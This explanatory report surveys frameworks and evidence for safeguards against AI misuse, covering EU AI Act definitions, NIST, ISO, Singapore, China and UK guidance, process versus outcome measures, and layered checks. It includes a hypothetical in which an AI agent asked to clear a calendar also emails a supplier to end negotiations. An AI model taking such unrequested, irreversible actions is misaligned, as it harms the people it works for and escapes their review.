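# Safeguards against the misuse of AI applications: what guidance frameworks recommend and how well the measures are shown to work

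## Background: kinds of misuse, who can prevent them, and what counts as evidence

AI applications are programs that use artificial intelligence to write text, score people, answer questions or carry out tasks. Employers use them to sort job applications, banks to assess borrowers, hospitals to read scans, lawyers to draft documents, and the public to chat. Any of these applications can do harm when people use it badly or fail to notice that it has gone wrong, so governments, standards bodies and companies have published guidance frameworks, which are sets of recommended practices for managing AI risk. Some frameworks are voluntary, some are technical standards and some accompany a law.

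Guidance frameworks recommend safeguards, meaning anything meant to make misuse or error less likely or less harmful. An impact assessment is a structured document, usually written before an application goes into use, that records who could be harmed and what the organisation will do about it. Human review, which frameworks also call human oversight, means that a person checks the output or actions of an AI application and can change or stop them. A usage policy is a set of written rules on who may use an application and for what. The other usual safeguards are staff training, limits on access and monitoring. Evidence that organisations carry out these measures is easily mistaken for evidence that the measures reduce harm.

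### Misuse and unintended deviation

Misuse, in the broad sense that safeguards have to deal with, is use of an AI application outside its intended purpose or against its rules, with or without intent to harm. Many writers use the word more narrowly. Schuett (2022), in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, separates misuse from accidents and structural risks, and notes that misuse is also called "malicious use". Under that definition, a well-meaning recruiter who screens job applications with a tool that wasn't built for it is not misusing the tool. The broad sense is more practical because the same safeguard, such as a blocked feature, may apply to both the recruiter and a fraudster, and because an organisation often cannot tell from its logs what a user intended.

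An unintended deviation is a departure from the planned use or behaviour that nobody chose, as when a clerk copies a wrong figure from an AI summary into a letter, or a program does more than its user asked. It can quickly become hard to say whether a deviation was chosen. A reviewer who approves a score without reading it, for example, has chosen to skip the check but not to make the mistake. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) ran into the same difficulty when it gathered 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorted them by cause, intent and timing. It could not attribute 21 per cent of the risks it coded to a human alone or an AI system alone, either because the source was vague or because the risk came from the two interacting.

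### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse in EU law

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, addresses misuse through two definitions in *Article 3*. "Provider" is the Act's word for the designer, the organisation that builds an AI model or application. The "intended purpose" is the use that the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

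Suppose a company sells a tool intended for summarising doctors' notes. A nurse who types in a patient's symptoms and asks what is wrong is using it outside that purpose, but anyone who has watched people use such tools would expect this, so the designer has to account for it. A burglar who uses the tool to work out from appointment notes when houses will be empty is also misusing it, but probably not in a way the designer had to foresee. The definition contains no test of intent, so it covers predictable misuse whether it is malicious or careless. The standard in *Recital 65*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, is "readily predictable human behaviour" given the characteristics and use of the particular system.

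Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a designer cannot narrow a product's intended purpose by excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service if the product's examples or general presentation promote those uses. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, and even the final version will not bind the courts. "High-risk" is the Act's category for systems in sensitive fields or in safety roles, and most of the Act's duties apply to these systems. If the company's brochure shows its note-summariser proposing diagnoses, on this reading diagnosis is part of the intended purpose, even if the manual excludes it.

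Both definitions are already in force, and the 2026 amendments to the Act did not change them, as the law firm Osborne Clarke shows in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but the duties that depend on them start later. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. No one can yet show what effect these duties have on harm.

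### Five recurring patterns

Deliberate harmful use is the kind of misuse most people think of first. For example, a fraudster might ask a chat application to write a text message in the style of a bank, then send it to pensioners. Written rules do little to stop someone who intends to break them, so prevention depends on the application's refusals and on monitoring.

Use outside the intended purpose is seldom malicious. A trade-press article, *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft's usage policy forbids screening job applications with Copilot, its general-purpose assistant, but an employee at a company screens CVs with it anyway to save an afternoon. The consequences for the employer could be large, because under the Act an organisation that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on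 the provider's duties. One lawyer in the article calls this a "massive time bomb", since a company might become a provider without noticing. The example does not settle whether one employee breaking the rules counts as the company changing the purpose.

Users can also rely on wrong output. *The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (2025), from the UK government's communications service, Government Communications, gives the example of a fictional analyst, Nithya, who urgently has to brief colleagues on a policy she hardly knows. She asks an AI tool, finds the answer convincing and pastes it into a document after a quick look for obvious errors. Colleagues cite the document before anyone finds that it is wrong. Nithya used the tool for roughly its intended purpose, so this is an unintended deviation. One common cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough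 checking. Experiments have measured how prone human reviewers are to it.

People also tend to enter confidential data in a hurry. For example, an office worker might paste a client's contract into a public chat application to get a summary. However good the summary is, any harm comes from the text having gone to an outside company, and perhaps from there to someone else. Government Communications lists haste among the obstacles to careful use, because a rushed user may not consider whether the material is sensitive.

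Finally, an agent can exceed its task. Agents are AI applications that can send email, change files or buy things, whereas older applications only produced text for someone to read. For example, a manager might ask an agent to clear Friday afternoon in her calendar. The agent cancels the meetings and then, because a supplier had asked to meet, emails the supplier to end the negotiations, which the manager did not ask for and the designer did not plan. A reader can reject a bad paragraph, but once the supplier has received the email, it is too late for human review to prevent the harm, so the review has to happen before the agent acts.

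### What designers, deployers and users control

The designer controls what the application can do, what it refuses, what it records, how it presents a doubtful answer, and what the instructions contain. For high-risk systems, *Article 9*, in the European Commission's online text, requires designers first to remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then to add controls for the risks that remain, and then to give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The duty covers only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce. Designers must evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse, but the step that calls for countermeasures refers only to risks that arise in intended use. A later paragraph and Recital 65 use wider wording, so this narrow reading is probably not intended. The recital does not require designers to give a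 system extra training to deal with foreseeable misuse, but it encourages them to consider it.

A deployer is the organisation that uses the application, such as a bank, hospital or employer. It decides whether to buy the tool, which staff get access, what data go in, how much time staff have for checking, and whether anyone looks at the results. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, will require deployers of high-risk systems in the EU to follow the instructions, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, monitor how the system runs, and assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. If deployers have reason to think that a system presents a serious enough risk even when staff follow the instructions, they will have to suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities.

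The remaining party is the user, who operates the application or reads its output. Users choose what to type in and whether to check, believe and act on what comes back. The law places little of the responsibility on them. Someone who uses a chatbot for private purposes is not a deployer under the Act, and so has none of a deployer's duties.

How much users control in practice depends on other people's decisions. Another invented character in the UK toolkit, a hiring manager called Sarah, must check an AI tool's scores before she shortlists anyone. She reads the scores and the reasons, finds them plausible and changes nothing. Government Communications traces the outcome to four decisions. Before Sarah opened the program, her employer had bought it to sift applications and made the training optional. Sarah then trusted the scores, partly because her employer had supplied the tool, and did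 not ask for a second assessor. The case is a thought experiment and is not evidence of how often this happens, but it illustrates why telling users to be careful may do little unless the deployer also gives them time, knowledge and permission to disagree.

### Process measures and outcome measures

Staff at a lending firm that uses AI applications in its branches might file 50 impact assessments in a year. If the compliance officer reports that number to the board, the board may be satisfied even though nobody knows whether customer complaints fell.

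The count of 50 assessments is a process measure, which shows that people carried out a safeguard. The numbers of training sessions held and accounts banned are also process measures. An outcome measure counts the harm that the safeguard is meant to reduce, in this case perhaps the number of borrowers the firm wrongly refused. Complaints are not a very good stand-in for that number, because many people who are wrongly refused never complain, and complaints can go up simply because the firm has put a complaint form on its website.

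Organisations have decent reasons to measure process, because the figures are easy to collect, available at once, and can be checked by an auditor. People who write guidance sometimes openly settle for such measures. In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) made recommendations for the voluntary risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and required each one to be "measurable or at least documentable". Where nobody could yet measure the probability or consequences of a risk, they aimed for a process that someone could at least verify. This is a sensible fallback when drafting guidance, but it is a mistake for readers to take a documented process as proof of lower risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this mistake the "measurement trap" and gives policies written and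 training delivered as examples. *The Moral Check* (2026) finds the same mistake in research on AI governance, where most authors judge a scheme by its committee meetings and documentation.

A process measure is still useful. If the firm had filed no assessments, nobody could credit assessments with a fall in complaints. But the number of assessments doesn't measure their quality, since all 50 forms could be copies of one. A rise or fall in a process measure can also mislead. If a chat provider bans twice as many accounts as last year, misuse may have doubled, detection may have improved, or the rules may have become stricter.

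### The missing comparison

Suppose the lending firm now does count complaints, and finds that they fell from 400 to 310 in the year of the assessments. The assessments may not have caused the fall, since in the same year the supplier may have improved the model, or fewer people may have applied for loans. To isolate the effect of the assessments, the firm would need to know how many complaints it would have received without them. It cannot observe that number, so the closest substitute is a comparison with a similar group that had no assessments.

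Say the 50 assessments came from 50 of the firm's 100 branches. In those branches complaints fell from 200 to 150. In the other 50 they fell from 200 to 160. Most of the drop happened with or without the safeguard, and the most one could put down to the assessments is the difference between the two falls:

(200 − 150) − (200 − 160) = 10 complaints

With counts of this size, a gap of 10 could easily be chance.

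How the branches ended up in each group also matters. If managers volunteered, the assessed branches may have had more careful managers, and complaints there might have fallen further even without the assessment. If head office started with its most troubled branches, the bias could run the other way. Assigning branches by lot removes both problems on average, which is why controlled experiments are such strong evidence of cause. Often this isn't possible, though. A law may bind every firm on the same day, or a hospital may be unwilling to leave some patients without a protection it believes in. Researchers then have to settle for comparisons with records from before the change, or with organisations that adopted the measure later.

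Without a comparison, people can miss a harm as easily as they can imagine a benefit. In another scenario from Government Communications, an organisation automates all the easy tasks of an employee named Marco so that he can concentrate on difficult ones. But the easy tasks had given him a chance to rest. He and his colleagues tire and their productivity drops. Because a drop in productivity can have many causes, the organisation may not realise that automation is responsible, and may respond by automating still more.

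### Rare and hidden harms

Some harms are too rare for one organisation to learn much from its own figures. If one lending decision in 10,000 leads to disaster for the borrower, a firm that makes 2,000 such decisions a year has about an 82 per cent chance of a year with no disasters ((1 − 1/10,000)^2,000). A safeguard that halved the risk would raise that chance to about 90 per cent. A firm with the safeguard and a firm without it would both usually report no disasters that year, and both might conclude that their precautions work. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the halving at the conventional level of statistical significance, a researcher would need about 450,000 decisions in each group.

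Other harms may be common without anyone recording them. A rejected applicant does not see the score that led to the rejection, and a client does not hear that their contract was entered into a chatbot. Government Communications observes that such problems usually surface only after an obvious harm or when a thorough investigation traces the chain of events. Few offices keep the records such an investigation would need. Legal reporting duties help only with severe harms, and a deployer can report only what it has noticed. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes death, serious damage to health or property, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, so Nithya's faulty briefing would probably not qualify.

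Counts of misuse also miss harms that people aren't looking for. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) reports that the measures researchers have built for AI ethics cluster around a limited set of well-known hazards, so there is no agreed way to count other kinds of harm. A new safeguard can also change what people notice. When a firm starts to monitor its chat logs, recorded misuse will normally rise in the first months even if actual misuse is falling.

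### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about safeguards comes in several forms. Reasoning can explain why a measure ought to work. Surveys record what experts expect and what organisations report about themselves. Controlled experiments compare people with and without a measure, usually on set tasks. Audits and document studies examine what organisations wrote down. Field studies observe a rule in real use, operating records show the number of overrides and blocked requests, and incident reports describe particular failures. Where there is little evidence on AI, results from other fields that have used the same measures for longer can suggest what to expect.

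## What the frameworks tell designers, deployers and users to do

The main guidance frameworks recommend largely the same safeguards. They differ more in whom they address, how precisely they describe each measure, and whether they are binding. As of December 2026, most of their recommendations are voluntary even in the European Union, because legislators have postponed the most demanding parts of the AI Act.

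### NIST's framework and its Generative AI Profile

The best-known voluntary framework is the AI Risk Management Framework (*AI RMF 1.0*, 2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is meant for any organisation that designs, deploys or uses AI, and it divides the work into four functions: Govern (assigning responsibility and writing policies), Map (describing what an application is for and whom it could affect), Measure (testing and tracking the risks) and Manage (deciding which risks to treat and how).

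Each function lists outcomes that the organisation should reach. Under Map, for example, the organisation should have defined, assessed and documented its processes for human oversight. The framework doesn't specify the number of reviewers, the minimum time for a check or the share of errors that reviewers should catch. Hospitals and banks can therefore both use it, but two organisations can follow it and give their reviewers very different jobs.

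NIST's Generative AI Profile of July 2024 applies the agency's AI Risk Management Framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It names 12 risks that such systems create or worsen and suggests about 200 actions. One is to establish "transparent acceptable use policies" that deal with illegal uses. Others include having testers attack a model before release and planning for the failure of a supplier's model. Designers and deployers each pick the actions that fit their role.

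In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 for public comment on 9 December 2026. The draft keeps the four functions but replaces "AI" in the title with "SI", for super intelligence. US agencies use the new term even for ordinary applications. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, uses it in a guide for bank examiners that covers credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service. The guide has headings on permitted use, human-in-the-loop controls, performance monitoring and documentation. Banks will find these harder to ignore than a voluntary framework because examiners can ask about each of them.

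Responsibilities after an incident are less settled. NIST held a workshop on incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. Its bulletin on the results, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), includes clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users in its list of future work.

### The ISO standards

ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, describes an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and regular reviews through which an organisation keeps its AI under control. It addresses organisations that develop, provide or use AI. An annex lists 38 controls, one of which requires the organisation to use an AI system in line with its intended uses and documentation. An organisation may leave out a control if it explains why.

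Outside auditors can certify that an organisation's AI management system meets ISO/IEC 42001, which makes the standard attractive to companies whose customers want proof. Certification does not test any particular application, so a certified employer may still have a hiring tool that ranks people badly.

ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, is a guide to impact assessments. It covers when to carry one out, who should take part, and what to record, including intended uses, foreseeable misuse and who could gain or lose. It contains only advice, so auditors cannot certify anyone against it.

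Following either standard does not establish that a company complies with EU law. Under the AI Act, a system is presumed to comply if it follows a "harmonised" standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and the EU lists in its Official Journal. The bodies missed deadlines for these standards in April and August 2025. According to European Parliament Research, they had published one by October 2026 and were still developing the rest. The published standard, which is separate from ISO/IEC 42001, covers quality management for organisations that provide AI systems.

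### The EU AI Act: duties in force and duties postponed

The AI Act is the only law among these frameworks. Legislators amended it in 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the postponement of the duties for high-risk AI systems as the most consequential change. In the regulation's recitals, the European Union cites late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the postponement.

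| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Support AI literacy among staff | Designers and deployers | 2 February 2025, in weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Designers | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark synthetic content in machine-readable form | Designers | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
| Keep to the ban on "nudifier" applications and AI-generated child abuse material | Designers and deployers | 2 December 2026 |
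| Risk management, human oversight and deployer duties for listed uses, such as hiring | Designers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI inside regulated products | Designers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

AI literacy is the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. The AI literacy duty covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. Organisations originally had to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of literacy. They now have to take measures that support its development, and the new text "does not require providers or deployers to guarantee any specific level" in any individual. Lewis Silkin expects firms to document training and awareness programmes without certifying anyone's competence. A firm can probably comply by recording a process measure, such as the number of courses it held, even if staff learned little from them.

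The ban on nudifier applications is stricter. It covers realistic intimate images of identifiable people made without their consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. The designer of a general image generator can break it without intending either use, if the design makes such images "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the product lacks adequate safeguards to prevent them reliably and to correct observed or reported misuse. The designer's compliance therefore depends on how well the safeguards work, and a thorough usage policy would be a poor defence if the filter behind it usually failed. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such material.

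Legislators have postponed most of the Act's duties on everyday misuse. Article 9 ranks safeguards in an order of preference long familiar from product safety, starting with design. In the European Commission's text, the article also requires designers of high-risk systems to manage risk throughout a system's life and to test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds they set in advance. Any remaining risk must be acceptable, but the article contains no figures, so designers largely decide how many errors are too many.

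*Article 14*, on human oversight, in the European Commission's text, requires the designer to enable reviewers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, halt it with a "stop" button or something similar, and stay aware of automation bias. The article specifies a number of reviewers only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities.

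The AI Act places much of the responsibility for automation bias on the designer, although the deployer decides how much time reviewers have and whether they can disagree with the system without getting into trouble. Laux and Ruschemeier call this division of responsibility asymmetric in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. The deployer must choose suitable reviewers and give them "the necessary support", which might include time, but the Act sets no minimum.

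The European Commission's text of Article 26 will require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. Deployers will have to tell individuals when such a system makes or assists decisions about them. Deployers that control the input data will also have to check that the data are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose.

Fewer deployers will have to write an impact assessment. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, another law firm's guide, lists public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit ratings or for life and health insurance. Ordinary private employers are not on the list. The 2026 amendments reduced the paperwork for listed deployers, who may refer to parts of an existing data protection assessment instead of repeating them and will get a questionnaire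 from the Commission's AI Office.

### Singapore and China

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026 for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. The framework's four parts cover limiting risks before deployment, keeping people accountable, adding technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. Typical measures include checkpoints at which a person must approve high-stakes or hard-to-reverse actions, and limits on the tools and data an agent can reach.

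The two measures would work differently on the agent that cancelled a manager's Friday meetings and then ended negotiations with a supplier. With a checkpoint, the agent would have drafted the email and waited for her to approve it. If it had only had access to her calendar, it couldn't have written to the supplier, whether or not anyone was paying attention. But an agent without email is less useful, since it can't tell the other attendees why their meeting was cancelled.

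China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, is broader, covering flaws in the technology itself, harms from its application and wider effects on society. A national standards committee issued it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. It proposes grading risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how many people it reaches, so the same chatbot could need stronger safeguards in a hospital than in a games shop. The framework is not binding, but China has separate binding rules, including some on generative AI services and the labelling of AI-generated content.

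Most frameworks reach users only through their employers or suppliers, but the Chinese framework has included advice for the general public since its first version in 2024. Users are advised, for example, to avoid entering sensitive information unnecessarily and to read a product's terms before using it. Issuing such advice takes the authorities very little effort, and they have no obvious way to check whether anyone follows it.

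### The UK toolkit on hidden risks

Government Communications wrote its toolkit for teams that introduce AI tools in an organisation and for the people who govern them. The toolkit is voluntary and grew out of the roll-out of Assist, a general-purpose AI tool for government communicators. A team first forms a working group with varied skills, then uses lists of questions to find risks, ranks them, chooses countermeasures and keeps reviewing them. The questions cover six kinds of risk, including poor checking of output, unsuitable uses, staff reactions and overreliance on technology.

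The toolkit is more practical than most about use outside the intended purpose. If staff use a tool for something it does badly, it recommends improving the tool for that task or directing them to a better one. For deliberate harm, it recommends only "Ban and monitor malicious uses". Treating the two cases differently makes sense because an easier way to finish a report will probably stop an employee from misusing a tool to do it, but won't deter a fraudster.

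Government Communications is sceptical of putting the responsibility on users through disclaimers and terms of use, since few people read them. It also recommends regularly comparing AI-assisted decisions with decisions that people made alone. Few other frameworks recommend anything close to an outcome measure. A difference between the two doesn't show which is better, but the organisation can use it to choose which decisions to examine.

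### One hiring assistant, from design to use

Suppose a software company in Antwerp builds a hiring assistant. It reads job applications, gives each one a score out of 100 with a short reason, and emails candidates to arrange interviews. The European Commission lists software that sorts CVs for recruitment among its examples of high-risk AI, so the postponed duties will cover the assistant.

The company begins with the intended purpose, to help recruiters decide which applications to read first. It then lists foreseeable misuse. A recruiter might treat a score of 60 as a pass mark and never open applications below it. A manager might enter the CVs of existing staff to decide whom to make redundant. The company addresses the first misuse mainly through design, by leaving out a button that would reject everyone under a given score. It cannot entirely prevent the second, so it adds a warning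 when a file looks like a staff record and explains the limits in the manual.

Before testing, the company decides that at least 90 of every 100 applicants whom experienced recruiters would invite must score in the top half, and that this rate may differ by no more than three percentage points between men and women. Another company could set the thresholds at 75 of every 100 and ten points. The Act lets designers of hiring tools assess their own compliance, so a lax threshold may go unnoticed until someone complains or an authority investigates.

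A furniture retailer now wants to buy the assistant. As an ordinary private employer, it doesn't have to do the impact assessment in the AI Act, but data protection law will probably require a separate one. If the retailer follows ISO/IEC 42005, it will record whom the system could harm, such as applicants with career gaps, and what it will do about that. It tells its staff representatives about the tool and adds a notice to its job advertisements.

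The retailer lets 14 recruiters who have completed a course use the assistant. Its usage policy limits the assistant to applications from outside the company and forbids its use in redundancies. In line with Singapore's advice on agents, the assistant can offer interview times by itself, but a recruiter must approve every rejection before it goes out.

One of the recruiters, Ines, receives 180 applications for five warehouse jobs. The assistant gives 38 points to a forklift driver who spent four years caring for her father. Ines opens the application, disagrees with the score and invites the driver to an interview, which is how the frameworks intend human review to work. But reading all 180 applications at three minutes each takes nine hours. If her manager wants a shortlist by the afternoon, Ines will probably check only the assistant's scores and reasons, as Sarah did in the UK toolkit's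 example. An auditor who looked only at the documents might still see nothing wrong, because the retailer would have assigned a trained person with the authority to override the system.

After three months, the retailer follows the UK toolkit by having recruiters judge 200 applications without seeing the assistant's scores. These recruiters invite applicants with career gaps noticeably more often than recruiters who use the assistant. The retailer reports this to the software company, which must include such findings in its risk management and may change the model. If the risk to applicants' rights looks serious enough, the retailer must also suspend the assistant.

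Few of these steps are compulsory under the AI Act today. In December 2026, the retailer has to support its recruiters' AI literacy, and the software company has to make sure candidates know they are corresponding with an AI system. Data protection and discrimination law also apply. Most of the remaining duties begin in December 2027, and even then they may not cover this product. A recital in the 2026 amendments allows a designer to keep selling a type of high-risk system without additional obligations if it lawfully sold the first unit before the deadline and has not significantly changed the design. This gives the company a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid significant improvements afterwards.

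### A count of recommended measures

In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues from MIT and other institutions extracted 831 recommended measures from 13 widely discussed documents of this kind, dated 2023 to 2025. They did the extraction themselves because the language models they tried sometimes invented, merged or omitted measures. They then sorted the measures into four categories with 23 subcategories.

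| Category | Measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Operational processes, such as testing and monitoring | 295 | 36% |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% |
| Technical and security measures | 101 | 12% |
| Not classified | 16 | 2% |

Testing and auditing is the largest subcategory, with 127 measures, followed by risk management with 125. The risk management figure is hard to interpret because the documents define the term differently. Some definitions cover finding, evaluating and reducing risks, while others also include the company's culture or the monitoring of a system in use.

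Staged deployment, in which a designer releases a system to a few users and checks it before admitting more, accounts for only 8 measures. Access management accounts for 23, a small number given how much it matters in everyday misuse. *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's public page for the database, includes acceptable use policies, identity checks on customers and bans on high-stakes applications among its examples of access management. Staff training and human review of individual outputs, which are central to the advice for deployers, have no subcategory of their own.

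These counts are a poor guide to importance, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. A document that splits one safeguard into ten actions adds ten to the total. NIST's Generative AI Profile supplied 203 measures and a UK government paper on the most advanced AI supplied 170, so two of the 13 documents account for 45 per cent of the database.

The choice of documents is also skewed towards companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier developers. Saeri and colleagues started from documents they considered eligible, followed the references and searched for work by prominent people and organisations. The final list includes a safety scorecard for leading AI companies and a Californian bill on frontier models. Of the frameworks described above, only NIST's Profile is on it. They note that buyers, users and affected communities received less attention, and they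 did not consider measures for particular sectors. The low count for access management may therefore reflect what people write about frontier models more than what they advise banks or hospitals to do.

### How much evidence the frameworks offer

Panels that write clinical guidelines often grade each recommendation by the strength of the evidence for it. None of the AI frameworks described here does this, so readers cannot tell whether a recommended measure rests on experiments or on a committee's judgement.

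NIST's Profile cites research when it describes risks, but its tables of suggested actions list only the risks each action addresses and have no column for evidence. The ISO standards and the AI Act state requirements and do not review studies. Article 9 of the AI Act requires designers to test high-risk systems to identify the most suitable risk management measures, so designers may produce some evidence once the duty applies. It doesn't require them to publish the results.

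The UK toolkit cites more research than most frameworks, but mainly to explain why safeguards fail. It refers to studies on the weaknesses of human review and disclaimers, but its lists of countermeasures have hardly any references. Government Communications says it began with thought experiments because there were few past cases to learn from, and it advises organisations to evaluate their own countermeasures. That is reasonable for a new field, but it leaves each organisation to find out separately whether a training course, for example, works.

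The MIT scan does not fill the gap. Saeri and colleagues define a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk", but they included measures because a document recommended them, without checking whether they had either effect. They say their classification does not evaluate the measures' effectiveness, cost or effects on one another. Four of the 13 documents do not link their measures to particular risks, so it would be difficult to design a test of those measures, because nobody has specified which harm they should reduce.

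The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of research on general-purpose AI by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, looked at risk management more widely and found limited evidence of how well the measures work in practice. For many of the measures, nobody has yet compared organisations that use them with organisations that don't, so the limited evidence doesn't show that they fail.

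## The reasoning behind the safeguards and its weak points

Frameworks rarely explain why a recommended measure should reduce harm. Each measure still depends on an assumed chain of cause and effect, usually with several steps, any of which can fail.

### What has to happen for each measure to work

An impact assessment prevents harm only if somebody foresees the harm, tells a person who can alter the application, and persuades that person to alter it, and the alteration then works. If each of these four steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the assessment prevents about 41 per cent of the harms it could have prevented (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Sometimes no alteration is enough. In his analysis of the draft AI Act, Schuett infers that a designer who cannot reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level must stop developing and deploying the system, although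 the draft did not say so explicitly. If managers refuse to consider cancelling projects, those with unacceptable risks will go ahead with extra precautions.

Human review works if a person notices a problem and can act before it does damage. A usage policy works if people know the rule, remember it when it applies, and are willing to follow it even when breaking it would save them time. The UK toolkit's advice to direct staff to a better tool helps with the last condition.

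Monitoring mostly limits how long harm lasts. Suppose an update makes a bank's lending application wrongly refuse 20 borrowers a week. If staff check refusals every four weeks, the fault will run for two weeks on average before they find it, and 40 borrowers will be wrongly refused. With a yearly check, the averages are 26 weeks and 520 borrowers. These averages assume that the check finds the fault and that somebody corrects it the same day. Even then, monitoring comes too late to prevent the first wrongful refusal, and it does little about a single irreversible act, such as an AI agent sending an email that ends a negotiation.

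### The order of preference in product safety

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, ranks protective measures in this order: inherently safe design, guards and protective devices, and information for users. On a paper shredder, these could be a slot too narrow for fingers, a switch that cuts the motor when someone opens the lid, and a sticker warning about ties and long hair. The guide bases the order on reliability. A narrow slot will probably stay narrow, but switches fail, people tape them down, and many users never read the sticker. Under the guide, information must not replace a design change or a guard that the designer could have provided.

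AI safeguards fit this order only roughly, but sorting them shows how many depend on someone behaving well every time.

| Measure | Closest step | Who has to act correctly each time |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a feature or denying an agent a permission | Safe design | Nobody |
| Automatic filters, identity checks and usage limits | Guard | Nobody, unless the guard fails or users get round it |
| Approval of single outputs or actions | Guard operated by a person | The reviewer |
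| Usage policies, warnings and disclaimers | Information | Every user |
| Staff training | Close to information | Every trained user |

Impact assessments and monitoring are missing from the table because they help an organisation choose and correct the other measures. Much of the advice for deployers falls in the bottom three rows. This is partly unavoidable, since deployers can't redesign what they buy, though they can sometimes switch off features. ISO/IEC notes that training, procedures and compulsory equipment often control risks better at work than at home. A usage policy should therefore achieve more in a bank than in a consumer chatbot's terms of service.

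Putting design changes ahead of guards and information suits single-purpose machines such as shredders better than chatbots. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that most AI risk standards date from before general-purpose systems and address narrower ones. A designer can remove a "reject all" button from a hiring tool, but an application that can write a friendly message from a bank can also write a fraudulent one. Such applications have to rely more on guards and information, however unreliable those are.

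### The arithmetic of layers

Frameworks recommend using several measures at once because any single measure can fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the review led by Bengio, compares this with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together reduce infections substantially although none is fully effective. The report calls for independent layers, meaning that a case that defeats one layer is no more likely than any other case to defeat the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that "nobody says what a layer is worth", although everyone recommends layers.

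Suppose a hospital's AI application drafts prescriptions, and 1,000 of the drafts contain a wrong dose. An automatic check misses 20 per cent of such errors, the doctor misses 30 per cent and the pharmacist 50 per cent. If their failures are independent, 200 errors get past the check, 60 of those get past the doctor and 30 reach patients:

0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3 per cent

But the check, the doctor and the pharmacist may all rely on the body weight in the patient's record, which is sometimes wrong. In the worst case, the doctor and the pharmacist both miss the same 200 errors as the check, and all 200 reach patients. The doctor would still catch 70 per cent of the 1,000 errors if she saw them all, but the check already catches all of those. The three layers together then miss 20 per cent, the same as the check alone.

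The truth will often lie in between. Say 100 of the errors defeat every layer, and failures on the other 900 are independent. To keep the same overall miss rates, the check must miss 100 of the 900, the doctor 200 and the pharmacist 400. The number of errors that reach patients is then

100 + 900 × (100/900) × (200/900) × (400/900) ≈ 110

This is 11 per cent, more than three times what simple multiplication gives. A fourth reviewer who misses half of all errors but has the same blind spot would only reduce the 110 missed errors to about 104. A reviewer with the same miss rate, but whose misses are unrelated to the others', would reduce them to 55. For this reason, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which considers catastrophic risks, argues that researchers should often prefer techniques that fail in different ways to techniques that fail less often.

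AI safeguards can fail together for several reasons. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes software development in which similar AI models write, defend and test the code, so a flaw in their shared blind spot can pass through every stage. Human reviewers aren't fully independent of the AI either. A recruiter who reads the AI's score and reasons before the application may start from the AI's mistake, and on a busy day everyone in the chain is rushed. Measurements in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) suggest that stacked AI checks fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

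### Safety as a control problem

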